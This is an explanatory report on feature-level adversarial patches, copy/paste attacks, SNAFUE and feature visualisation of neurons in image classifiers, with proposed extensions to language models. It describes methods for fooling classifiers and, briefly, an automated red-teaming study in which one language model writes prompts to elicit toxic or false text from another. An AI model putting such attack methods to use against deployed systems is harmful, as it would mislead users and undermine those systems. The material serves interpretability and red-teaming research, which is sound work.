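# Using feature-level adversarial attacks to visualise individual neurons and to study language models

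## What feature attacks and feature visualisation are, and how they are related

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which are set by training on data. A common example is an image classifier, which takes in the pixel values of a picture and outputs a confidence for each class on a fixed list, such as "bee" or "fly". The calculation passes through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, called its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. A neuron with a high activation on pictures of dogs and a low one on everything else looks like a dog detector, but this is hard to confirm, because nobody chose what the neuron should detect and no set of test pictures covers every input the network might receive.

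Researchers have long optimised the inputs of trained networks for two purposes. In an adversarial attack, they adjust an input until the network gets it wrong. In feature visualisation, they adjust an input until a chosen part of the network activates strongly, to see what that part responds to. This report examines a proposal to visualise both image and language models using feature-level attacks, a kind of adversarial attack whose results people can recognise and describe.

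### Adversarial examples that people can and cannot read

The best-known adversarial examples make a tiny change to an image's pixels. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes how an optimiser can alter a photograph of a school bus so that it looks nearly identical but the network labels it "ostrich". The change usually looks like coloured noise when it is magnified enough to see. Such an attack proves that the network can fail, but a person can learn almost nothing from it about why.

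But the noise does carry information for the network. In an interview with Filan (2023), Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher who works on both attacks and interpretability, described a 2019 experiment in which researchers perturbed images towards a target class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new network on the result. Although almost all the labels looked wrong to humans, the new network still did meaningfully well on fresh, unaltered images. The perturbations must therefore have contained useful patterns that humans couldn't see, a kind of feature Casper called "the enemy of interpretability".

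A feature-level attack fools a model by changing features that people can recognise, rather than individual pixels. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau et al., 2021) was inspired by the ringlet butterfly, whose wing spots stun its predators. The spots work on many observers and against many backgrounds, and anyone can say what they are. To create something similar for a classifier, the paper optimises a generator code rather than pixels. A generator code is the internal representation that an image-generating network turns into a picture.

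In their leading example, the researchers wanted a patch that would make ResNet50, a standard classifier, label bees as flies. Optimising the patch pixel by pixel produced high-frequency texture with no coherent object in it, whereas optimising it through the generator produced coloured circles. The circles suggested a hypothesis about the network that could be tested with ordinary photographs, so the researchers pasted a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network gave 55% confidence to "bee" before the change and 97% to "fly" after it. They call this a copy/paste attack, in which one natural image is inserted into another to cause a predicted misclassification. This is a single picture, and the network was not very confident in "bee" to begin with, but few people would have thought of trying a traffic light without seeing the circles.

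### Feature visualisation and its alternative

The idea of visualisation is older than the networks. In the 1950s the neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found one cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain angle. For an artificial neuron there is no need to guess at images, since calculus can supply them. Nguyen and colleagues write the problem, which Erhan, Bengio and others introduced under the name activation maximisation, in roughly this form:

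$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; [\,f(x) - R(x)\,]$$

Here *x* is an input, *f(x)* is the activation of the chosen unit, and *R(x)* is a penalty that grows as the input becomes less natural. A unit can be one neuron, a channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image), a class output, or any other internal quantity that one can maximise. The network's parameters stay fixed. The search starts from random noise, computes how each pixel must change to raise *f*, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats.

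Without the penalty, this mostly fails. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that strongly activates a classifier's "bell pepper" output but in which no person would see a pepper. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) write in *Feature Visualization* that "without any constraints on images, we end up with adversarial examples." A usable method therefore needs a prior, which is anything that keeps the result close to natural inputs. A weak prior might penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. Another common technique is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before every step, which suppresses fragile patterns. The strongest priors are learned. The search runs over generator codes *h* and maximises *f(G(h))*, where *G* is the generator, so it can only find images the generator can produce. These images look the most realistic, but a well-formed eye in one of them may reflect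 the unit or merely the generator's tendency to produce eyes.

A step beyond using the strongest prior is to skip optimisation, run a large collection of images through the network and keep those with the highest activations, called the top dataset examples. These are all genuine inputs and tend to be varied, and the same search can find images that activate the unit only weakly, whereas optimisation generally yields one extreme case. But a photograph contains many things at once. In a hypothetical example from the textbook chapter *Learned Features*, the top images for a channel show a dog with a tennis ball, so it is unclear whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or the combination. Nguyen and colleagues add that the usual nine top images may all illustrate just one of several things that activate the unit.

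Searching a dataset is also limited by what the dataset contains. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) emphasises this limit. Suppose somebody has planted a trojan in a network, a deliberate link between a trigger in the input and an unexpected output. A search can't expose the trigger unless the dataset happens to contain it, but an optimiser may be able to build it from scratch.

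In practice the two methods correct each other. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, Olah and colleagues first obtained an optimised image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which might suggest that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images together, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so fur texture seemed a better description. The dataset examples were broadly consistent with this, and included an image of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

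### The same search with a different target

The attack on the bee fits the formula above with little change. Casper and colleagues minimise a loss that falls as the network grows more confident in the target class, plus a penalty on unnatural features. This is the same as maximising the log of the class confidence minus the penalty, so *f* is a class output, whereas in a visualisation it is often an inner neuron. *Learned Features* explains that both techniques maximise the activation of a unit, but an attack starts from the image to be altered, while a visualisation typically starts from noise.

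The starting point can affect which features appear. Casper and colleagues also tried plain visualisation on the bee problem, optimising some whole images to maximise the "fly" output and others to maximise "bee". They found only limited evidence of anything like a traffic light in the fly images. They suggest that such visualisations show what is typical of flies, whereas their patch had to work inside pictures of bees and so showed what changes the classification from bee to fly. Bees and flies share most of their typical features, but the features that decide between them need not be shared. They compared only a handful of class pairs by eye, so the result supports this explanation without settling it.

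The larger difference is what counts as success. An attack succeeds when the network gives an answer that a human would reject. A patch that plainly depicts a fly would be a poor attack, since reporting a fly would be reasonable, and Casper and colleagues add optional penalties on patches that resemble the target class. The same patch would be a good visualisation of the "fly" output. A patch of noise can fool the network reliably even if an observer learns nothing from it. A visualisation succeeds only if the viewer forms a correct belief about the unit, which is much harder to measure than a misclassification.

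Casper nevertheless told Filan that studying attacks and studying interpretability are "inextricably connected". He argued that anyone who can state what fools a network has already said something about how it works, even if not something very rich. That seems right for the traffic light, but less obviously right for an inner neuron, because its output is not an answer that could be wrong.

### Units with several meanings

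Many neurons detect more than one thing. Olah and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet whose optimised images contain cats' faces, foxes' faces and the bodies of cars. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the illustration of a language-model neuron that fires on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are a problem for any method that searches for a maximum, because the search stops at one peak. A person who saw only the cats would form a confident but badly incomplete idea of the neuron. Rewarding several images for differing helps, as it did with the fur, but Olah and colleagues warn that this reward can itself introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes.

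The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, the space whose axes are the individual neurons, and letting the directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs. Each neuron is one coordinate in this space, so it responds somewhat to every feature whose direction points partly along its axis.

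Superposition may not fully explain polysemantic neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, argues that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even where there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) mentions that this could happen if the features point in directions that do not line up with the neurons.

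On either account, the remedy is to maximise a better-chosen direction instead of a neuron. In 2017, Olah and colleagues found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons did, and wrote that they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have since become the most widely used way to choose them. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes how SAEs work in vision models. An encoder maps the list of numbers that represents an input inside the network to a much longer list, and training pushes most entries of the longer list to zero. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the original list from the few entries that remain. Each entry in the longer list is called an SAE latent and has a corresponding direction in activation space.

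Many latents are much closer to having one meaning than neurons are, which is why they are now such common targets. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) even describes a consensus that interpretability must move beyond the neuron as its unit. Optimising for a latent instead of a neuron changes only *f(x)* in the formula, which becomes the latent's activation. Visualisation is still needed, because an SAE produces its latents without labels and somebody has to work out what each of them responds to.

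### The 2022 proposal and what it leaves open

Casper and colleagues presented their attack at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. Their experiments concern the class outputs of image classifiers. In the discussion, they suggested that the method "may be useful for feature visualization" of internal neurons and that an analogous approach can be used for text. They tested neither idea, but said they were working on a method for text.

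The suggestion about neurons was the smaller step, because Nguyen had already published a method in 2016 that searches generator codes for images that activate a chosen neuron. The attack would add the requirement that a feature still activate the neuron when it appears in many different photographs, at random places and under blurring or rotation. Casper and colleagues came close to trying this in the 2023 image study, which compared ordinary visualisations of inner neurons with feature-level attacks, but they aimed the attacks only at output classes.

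There is no clear sign that the promised text method was published. *Stephen Casper*, the list of his publications in the computer science bibliography dblp, runs to spring 2025 and contains no title that describes one. The paper nearest in subject is *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which describes training one language model to write prompts that make another produce toxic or false text. The reward for a prompt depends on how a separate classifier scores the resulting text, so the search does not maximise the activation of any internal unit of the model under attack. The paper does not present this as the promised method, and treating it as such would be a guess.

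Either suggestion requires an objective for the unit, a prior, and a check that the resulting interpretation is right. Choosing the objective takes more thought than it did for the bee, where the problem already specified the target class. A latent in a language model has a separate activation at every token (the word or piece of a word that the model processes at one position), and the objective has to specify which of these counts. Raising one unit's activation can also raise its neighbours'. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimised for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, and that a researcher who wants to see what is peculiar to one unit should maximise its activation relative to the rest of the layer.

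For images the prior can be a generator, and better generators have become available since 2022. Text is harder because tokens are discrete. There is no small step from one word towards another, and the obvious penalties on pixels have no counterpart in text. Generated prompts tend to read unnaturally. One from the 2023 language-model study begins "Republicans are accusing Republicans Republicans of using claims", and Casper and colleagues could not say whether such repetitions helped the prompts to work or were by-products of the prompt-writing model.

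An attack can be checked with almost no extra work, unlike a visualisation. A high activation shows that the search succeeded, but not that a person has interpreted the result correctly. In the same study, for example, the prompt-writer raised the share of text scored as false from 61% to 95%, as measured by a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims. Yet the text showed no apparent tendency to be untrue, and was mostly toxic or violent material that made no factual claim.

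Recognisable pictures carry a subtler version of this risk. The 2023 image study points out that a synthetic feature may influence a network through some hidden pattern rather than through what a person sees in it. This could have been true of the circles on the bee, but the photograph of a traffic light was the evidence against it. The corresponding test for an inner unit is to write down what the unit is supposed to respond to, then measure its activations on natural inputs that fit the description and on others that do not.

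## The feature-level attack: method, experiments and adaptation to a neuron

Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, an existing image generator, to make the patch of coloured circles that caused ResNet50 to mistake bees for flies. BigGAN passes random numbers and a class label through a series of blocks. Each block outputs a grid of numbers, and BigGAN turns the last grid into a picture. The attack adds a perturbation, δ, to the output of one block and adjusts δ by gradient descent, while the parameters of the generator and the classifier stay fixed. Small changes to BigGAN's inputs also helped.

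The researchers tried three main ways of putting the feature into an image. In a patch attack, the generator produces a small square picture that covers a sixteenth of a photograph. A region attack starts with an image generated by BigGAN instead of a photograph. It replaces the numbers in one square of the intermediate grid, and the remaining blocks then render the whole scene, so the new feature can blend into its surroundings. A generalised patch is a cut-out from a region attack. To make one, the researchers compare the images before and after the attack, smooth the difference, keep the tenth of the pixels that changed most, and paste that shape into other images. Of the three, plain square patches generally worked best.

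### What the attack optimises

The loss is an average over random draws:

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L_{\text{x-ent}}\big(C(a),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big) + L_{\text{reg}}(a)\Big], \qquad a = A(x,\delta,t,l)$$

Here *x* is a source image, *t* a transformation, *l* a position, and *a* the image produced by inserting the feature into *x*. *C* is the classifier under attack. The cross-entropy term is minus the log of *C*'s confidence in the target class, so it falls as the attack succeeds.

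A patch that works on only one photograph, in one corner, barely lowers this average, so the optimiser has to find a feature that works on many photographs, in many positions, and after the transformations. For patches, these include blur, noise, rotation, and changes of colour and perspective, which roughly mimic what happens when somebody photographs a printed patch. If the source images all show bees, the patch only has to work on bees, but if they come from all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which ResNet50 was trained, it has to work on nearly anything. The attack is then called universal.

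The second part of the loss keeps the feature readable:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(a) = \lambda_1 TV(a) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{logistic}}[D(p)] + \lambda_3 H[C'(p)] - \lambda_4 L_{\text{x-ent}}[C'(p),\,y_{\text{targ}}]$$

Every attack uses *TV*, or total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The remaining terms are optional and apply to *p*, the patch alone, resized to fill a whole image. *D* is BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell generated images from photographs, and its term falls as the patch looks more like a photograph. *H* is the entropy of the class probabilities from an auxiliary classifier *C′*, which is low when *C′* assigns almost all the probability to one class. The last term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as *C′* assigns the target class a lower probability.

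Together these terms favour a realistic picture of some definite thing other than the target, but nobody specifies what. Casper and colleagues call such a patch "disguised", though they aim to show people a realistic feature they wouldn't have expected to cause the mistake, not to deceive them. For *C′* they used classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, which gave more readable patches than ordinary classifiers did.

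### How well the patches worked

To find out which components mattered, the researchers compared the full patch attack with six versions that lacked the generator, one or all of the disguise terms, or both the generator and the disguise terms. For each of the seven versions, they made universal patches with random target classes, discarding any that the network classified as the target class when given the patch alone, until they had 250. They then measured the network's average confidence in the target class for each patch over 100 source images.

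The ordinary pixel-level patch, made with neither the generator nor the disguise terms, was the weakest attack and had one of the lowest rates of passing the disguise test. Among some of the other versions, the stronger attacks were less well disguised. Confidence varied widely from patch to patch, partly because some target classes are easier than others.

It is harder to say whether the patches were readable. The researchers estimated realism from how confidently another classifier, Inception-v3, assigned each patch to some class. The full version and the version without the discriminator term scored best, so the term, which was meant to add realism, made little difference by this measure. But the field began with images that classifiers label confidently and people cannot read, so a classifier's confidence is a poor substitute for human judgement. The only human judgement in the comparison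 was the researchers' own impression, which favoured the full version.

Casper and colleagues tested whether a patch could succeed simply by showing the target class. They shrank real photographs of the target class to patch size and pasted them in place of the adversarial patches. The mean target confidence was 0.0024, and 0.0018 for crops from the centre of such photographs, so a small picture of the target is far from enough to fool the network on an arbitrary photograph. A patch might still work by exaggerating the target's features. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly depicts a crane, but its colours and patterning also resemble a pufferfish. The researchers suggest that the crane might fade when the patch is shrunk, leaving the pufferfish-like patterning more prominent.

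The patches also worked when printed, though less well. The researchers made 100 more disguised universal patches, printed the ten best, and photographed each next to nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The mean target confidence over these 90 photographs was 0.312, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The standard deviation was 0.318, so some photographs fooled the network thoroughly and others hardly at all.

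Many patches optimised against a group of other classifiers failed to transfer to ResNet50, but a sizeable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1. Training networks on attacked images from five pairs of similar classes, such as lions and tigers, raised accuracy on a test mixing attacked and ordinary images by an average of 42 percentage points.

### The copy/paste test

Casper and colleagues ran copy/paste tests on four pairs of classes to check whether the network responds to what a person sees in the patch, which the results above don't show. They made features without the disguise terms, looked for any that resembled a real object, and pasted photographs of that object into 50 images of the source class. For three of the pairs, they allowed themselves ten attempts at choosing a photograph.

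The published examples are the six images, out of 50, in which the target confidence rose most. They show that such mistakes exist, but because they are best cases, they give little evidence of how often a traffic light changes the label of a bee. A follow-up paper acknowledged that one of the four pairs, which aimed to turn traffic lights into flies, failed entirely. That pair was still useful because its features looked different from those for bees and flies, so the attack had evidently adapted to the source images.

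An earlier experiment handled the statistics better. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through a classifier, averaged similar activations and visualised the averages. When they compared the features that favour "grey whale" with those that favour "great white shark", they noticed something like a baseball among the shark features. One detector seemed to respond both to red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink gums. Pasting a baseball into a picture of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and enlarging the baseball enough changed it to "baseball". They then tried ten patches per class pair on 1,000 images and flipped the label to the target about 40% of the time. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, in case it was working merely by covering up the original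 object. Casper and colleagues report no such control, and hiding part of a bee might make it look more like a fly whatever the patch depicts.

The comparison with ordinary visualisations gave much the same result for elephants as for bees. Pasting a blue object into a picture of an Indian elephant could change the label to "African elephant", yet the visualisations of African elephants looked no bluer than those of Indian ones. But in both cases, the people inspecting the visualisations already knew which feature they were hoping to find.

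The method also takes repeated attempts, and Casper and colleagues advise users of their code to "always run multiple trials". The more requirements the researchers imposed at once, the less often an attack succeeded and the more patches they had to screen. The quality of the generator also limits the method, though newer models should relax this limit. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, optimises codes for the image decoder of Stable Diffusion, but it does so to fool classifiers other than the one used in the optimisation, rather than to produce readable features.

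### Replacing the human eye: SNAFUE

A copy/paste test depends on somebody looking at strange pictures and thinking of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with a method called SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. It works as follows:

1. Make 30 synthetic patches for a source and target class, and keep the ten that fool the network best.
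2. Run these and 265,457 natural images through the network, and record the activations in the last layer before the class outputs. This gives a long list of numbers for each image, called its embedding.
3. Find the 300 natural images whose embeddings point in the direction most similar to that of any synthetic patch, leaving out those for which the target class is among the network's top ten guesses.
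4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 source images at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the target confidence most.

The comparison in the third step gives more weight to the synthetic patches that fooled the network best, and less to numbers that vary a lot between synthetic patches. The natural images need to be embedded only once, so the same collection can be used for every pair of classes.

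With a smaller classifier, ResNet18, SNAFUE found working patches for all nine copy/paste attacks that the researchers knew had succeeded against ImageNet classifiers. The patches usually had features similar to the originals. The researchers then paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes that the network most often confused it with. Many of the resulting mistakes are easy to describe. For example, adding a cat to a picture of an envelope makes the network label it a "carton", and adding a small child to a picture of a bicycle built for two makes the network label it a "tricycle".

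Of the 50,000 natural patches that survived screening, 6.9% changed at least half of the source images to the target class. In a control with equally heavy screening, 10.4% of patches cut from photographs of the target class did so. So when two classes are similar, patches of surprising objects can come fairly close to the success rate of patches from the target class. SNAFUE does much worse when the classes are dissimilar. In 100 attempts to make items of clothing look like traffic-related objects, only one natural patch in 1,000 worked on half the images, even though the synthetic patches usually did.

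It is less clear how much the synthetic patches contribute. Success rose as the researchers screened more natural images, but making 4 synthetic patches worked about as well as making 64. Casper and colleagues think the synthetic patches were probably redundant, each leading to the same few features, and warn that some weaknesses might go unnoticed as a result. Another possibility is that most of the success comes from the screening. A control that screened 300 randomly chosen natural images for each pair would separate these explanations, but they do not report one. SNAFUE and the original attack did best of nine tools in the group's tests with planted trojans, which is some evidence that the synthetic patches help.

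SNAFUE's results also still need a person to interpret them. In one case the ten selected images shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell which of these mattered. The researchers tried to automate this step too, by captioning each image and asking ChatGPT to summarise the captions. It correctly identified the cats and the children but described a set of black and white birds as just "birds", leaving out the colours that made them resemble killer whales. Current models would probably do better. The paper also proposes a version for text. It would optimise a perturbation to a language model's internal activations, which can be changed in small steps, and then look for natural phrases with similar activations. This would avoid optimising words directly.

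### A version for an internal neuron

Nobody appears to have published the neuron version that Casper and colleagues suggested in 2022. What follows is a reconstruction from their loss function, and its behaviour is untested. For a unit *u* with activation *f<sub>u</sub>*, the loss might become

$$\min_\delta\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[-f_u(a) + \lambda_1 TV(a) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{logistic}}[D(p)] + \lambda_3 H[C'(p)] + \lambda_4 \max_i\, \text{sim}(p, d_i)\Big]$$

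where the *d<sub>i</sub>* are the unit's top dataset examples and *sim* measures how alike two images are.

**Negative activation replaces cross-entropy as the loss.** This changes how the search behaves. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so once the network is confident, the optimiser can gain little more from it and mainly reduces the penalties. Many units have no upper limit, so the optimiser can keep raising the activation even as the result becomes less readable. *Gradient-free activation maximization for identifying effective stimuli* (2019) optimised generator codes for internal units, and one unit reached 72.42 on an optimised image but only 40.55 on the best of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. It would be sensible not to reward activation beyond the highest value that natural images produce. Cross-entropy also makes the classes compete, and subtracting the average activation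 of the rest of the layer would restore that competition.

A channel in a convolutional network has an activation at every position in the image. Averaging over all of them would dilute the effect of a patch that covers a sixteenth of the area, so it would be better to measure the maximum activation or the activation at the patch.

**The visualisation depends on the source images.** If every *x* is a street scene, the optimised patch shows what excites the unit in street scenes, which an ordinary visualisation cannot show. But the benefit may be smaller than it was for bees and flies, where the patch had to outweigh the evidence for "bee". An inner unit has no competing class to outweigh, so the patch's surroundings matter only if they change how the unit responds to it. A unit in an early layer receives input from only a small part of the image, and if the patch fills that part, the street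 has no effect. Choosing the source images should help more with deeper units, which receive input from most of the scene.

Two published methods are close to this. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) exaggerates whatever in a photograph activates a chosen neuron, with a penalty that keeps the network's intermediate activations close to those for the original. Applying the penalty in an early layer gives recognisable changes, whereas applying it to the pixels produces faint patterns over the whole image, and applying it in a very deep layer allows hallucinated objects. *NeuroInspect* (2023) raises a neuron's activation and the score of a chosen class together, and also rewards resemblance to a text description of the class. It therefore shows what the neuron contributes to that class, not what activates the neuron against a given background.

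*Feature Accentuation* also shows that an optimiser can add a feature to an image as well as exaggerate one already there, which is a risk for any conditional picture. In its example, maximising the "school bus" output from a photograph of an iguana produced bus-like features, although the network had detected nothing bus-like in the iguana. Likewise, a patch that strongly activates a unit in street scenes need not resemble anything found in streets. One should at least report the unit's activation on the same scenes without the patch. Subtracting this baseline does not affect the optimisation, because the baseline does not depend on δ, but it shows how much of the activation is due to the patch.

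The transformations and the total variation penalty need adjusting to the unit. Random rotation is harmless when the target is "fly", because a fly is recognisable at any angle. But a unit that detects lines at one angle would respond to only some of the rotated patches. The search might then settle on a ring or a star, which contains lines at every angle, and so hide which angle the unit detects. Random colour changes could similarly hide which colour a colour detector responds to. Total variation penalises fine texture, which some units detect.

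**The realism requirement carries over to neurons unchanged, but the requirement to look like some class does not.** The entropy term pushes the patch towards one of the auxiliary classifier's classes, and many units detect something that has no class. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, inspected 128 neurons in a scene classifier and judged that 88 had a coherent meaning. Of those, 28 detected visual patterns that cut across ordinary categories. One responded to cradles, buses and fire escapes, apparently because all of them have vertical rails. A search that had to produce a recognisable object might return a convincing cradle and mislead the viewer about what the neuron detects. For most inner units it would be safer to set λ<sub>3</sub> to zero.

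**"Not the target class" has no counterpart for an unlabelled unit**, because there is no known right answer to exclude. One possible replacement is the penalty on resemblance to top dataset examples, which would direct the search towards whatever else activates the unit. This is most useful for polysemantic units, which made up 31% of Mu and Andreas's sample. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) tackles the same problem by running a separate search for each type of image that activates a neuron. It produced both storefronts and rows of vegetables for the "grocery store" output. That method takes its types from the dataset, whereas a search with the penalty could in principle find a type that the dataset lacks.

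If the unit has only one meaning, the penalty drives the search away from it and may produce a strange picture that wrongly suggests a second. The researcher should therefore run the search with and without the penalty. If the activation collapses when the penalty is on, the unit may well have a single meaning, although the search could also have failed for other reasons. The researcher should also measure resemblance with a different network, since the layer that contains the unit would rate images as similar partly because they all activate that unit strongly.

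SNAFUE is of limited use here because the ordinary search for top dataset examples already finds natural images that activate a unit. Comparing embeddings would save work only in the conditional case, where the alternative is to paste every candidate into many scenes.

### A copy/paste check for a neuron

Suppose the patches optimised for a unit in street scenes look like striped awnings. To test whether the unit responds to striped awnings, a researcher could paste photographs of them into street scenes at random positions, then do the same in those scenes with a patch of noise and with near misses, such as plain awnings and striped shirts. The researcher would measure the change in the unit's activation rather than the predicted class. The description passes if striped awnings raise the activation much more than the noise and the near misses do, and to a level that is high compared with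 the unit's activations on natural images.

Mu and Andreas ran the closest published experiment. They described each neuron in the last hidden layer with a logical formula over labelled concepts, such as "water and not blue", and used the formulas to edit images by hand. A neuron that supports the class "clean room" also fires for ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". They did the same for a language model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons fires on the word "nobody" and supports the answer "contradiction". The model correctly predicted that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal, but its prediction became "contradiction" when Mu and Andreas changed this to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking".

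These are good demonstrations, but they test the neuron indirectly. The researchers recorded the final answer, to which many neurons contribute, and they could predict how it would change only because a single weight connects each neuron in that layer to each class. Answers can also be misread. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, studied a neuron that responds to both animals and vehicles, and found that pasting in a military vehicle produced the label "amphibian". They took this for an animal class and called it completely unrelated to the vehicle, but the full ImageNet label is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", so the network's answer was close.

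Measuring the activation itself avoids this. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tested a neuron labelled "cross walk" on 47 newly collected photographs of crosswalks and on photographs of other things. It reports that 91% of the crosswalk photographs and 29% of the others reached at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation of 10.90. Those percentages can't be right as stated, because the mean activations were 4.17 and 0.67. They probably count any activation above zero. If so, more than a quarter of the unrelated photographs activated the neuron to some degree, which an experiment without controls would have missed. The difference in means still supports the label.

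Newer methods use image generators to supply the test pictures. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) generates images from a proposed description and counts how many activate the neuron strongly. *LINE* (2026) instead has an image-editing model remove the described object from a photograph, to see whether the activation drops. Removal tests whether the object caused the activation in its natural setting, which pasting cannot do. But the editor sometimes leaves part of the object behind or adds artefacts, which makes it unclear whether the description or the editing was at fault. Pasting has a similar weakness, since every pasted photograph adds its own edges and background. The near misses should therefore have the same size, outline and kind of background as the photographs under test.

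## Demonstrations on images: generating what a unit responds to

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced the search over generator codes that the neuron version of the 2022 attack would build on. Researchers have since applied the idea to cells in monkeys' brains, to image generators that take text prompts, and to SAE latents. The pictures have become much more realistic, but only a few experiments have tested whether they accurately show what the unit responds to.

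### Why optimising pixels gives noise

*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) explains that the pixel changes that raise a unit's activation often contain a lot of fine detail, whereas natural photographs consist mostly of smooth, coarse variation. This mismatch is worse for units in deeper layers. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) says that each convolutional block between the image and the unit adds checkerboard patterns to the gradient.

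In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem in terms of probability. Let *y* stand for the target unit being the most active in its layer. A search for images that are both natural and activating then takes steps of this form:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(y \mid x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \text{noise}$$

The first gradient raises the unit's activation relative to its neighbours, the second makes the image more natural, and the noise adds variety. Plain pixel ascent sets ε<sub>2</sub> to zero, which amounts to assuming that television static is as likely as a photograph of a dog. The usual penalties are rough approximations of *p(x)*. A penalty on extreme pixel values favours images in which most pixels are close to average, while total variation and blurring favour images in which neighbouring pixels are similar.

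A Fourier parameterisation describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and the search adjusts these waves instead of the pixels. Under plain gradient ascent, adjusting the waves leads to the same steps as adjusting the pixels, apart from their overall size, so the parameterisation does not inherently suppress fine noise, although Zhu and Cangelosi write that it does. The benefit comes from rescaling the waves so that coarse ones change faster than fine ones, as Olah and colleagues did in 2017. Szokalski and Modrzejewski, who rescale the gradient directly, point out that this does not move the peaks of the activation. It makes the search more likely to climb towards a smooth peak.

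These remedies improve the texture of the images but not their composition. An image optimised for "bell pepper" may contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. It is then unclear whether the network never learned the shape of a pepper, or whether adding more shiny green skin was just an easier way to optimise the image.

Researchers still use methods without a generator. Zhu and Cangelosi visualised intermediate channels in several classifiers and judged the results by eye. In MobileNet, a small classifier, they saw edges in the early layers, grids and honeycombs in the middle layers, and textures like fur and eyes in the later ones. *SALVE* (2025) applies the same method to SAE latents in an image network, using random transformations and penalties on large pixel values and total variation. MACO (Fel et al., 2023) sets the strength of each wave that makes up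 the image to its level in natural images and optimises only the phase, which determines where the wave's peaks fall. VITAL (2025) pushes the network's intermediate activations towards the statistics that real images produce.

### Searching generator codes for a neuron

Nguyen and colleagues worked mainly with CaffeNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier. Its sixth layer turns an image into 4,096 numbers. They took an existing generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to do the reverse and produce an image from those numbers. The training rewarded the generator for images that resembled the original photograph, produced similar activations in CaffeNet, and fooled a discriminator. The search then looks for the code

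$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; [\,\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\,]$$

where *G* is the generator, Φ<sub>h</sub> is the activation of neuron *h*, and λ is 0.005. The researchers also clipped each number in the code to a range based on its values for real photographs, which improved the images substantially. The choice of layer mattered too. Generators that worked from CaffeNet's earlier, convolutional layers tended to produce repeated fragments, while the one for the sixth layer produced coherent objects.

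They chose the settings that gave the best-looking images rather than the highest activations. They also found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it activated its neuron.

Hidden neurons were a harder test than class outputs because the generator had learned from whole photographs, while many hidden neurons detect small patterns that do not look like objects. Nguyen and colleagues generated images for example neurons in all eight layers and compared them with images from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, which penalises total variation and starts from averaged photographs. The two methods often agreed about what a neuron detects. The generator produced more realistic colours and textures, but it did badly on the faces of people and animals.

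They also visualised hidden neurons in a network that classifies scenes. Other researchers had already found the regions of real photographs that activated these neurons, and people had labelled what the regions had in common. The generated images fitted the human labels and sometimes added to them. For example, images generated for a neuron labelled "TV screen" also showed people on television. In the later hidden layers, the images seemed to blend different objects together, as one would expect if the neurons were polysemantic. All these comparisons were by eye, so they give no error rate.

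Output neurons gave the most striking pictures, such as a single table lamp with a shade and a base. Some results also helped reveal faults. When the researchers generated whole videos for a network that recognises human activities, the frames did not follow on from one another, which suggested that the network did not use frame order. They then shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network's output barely changed.

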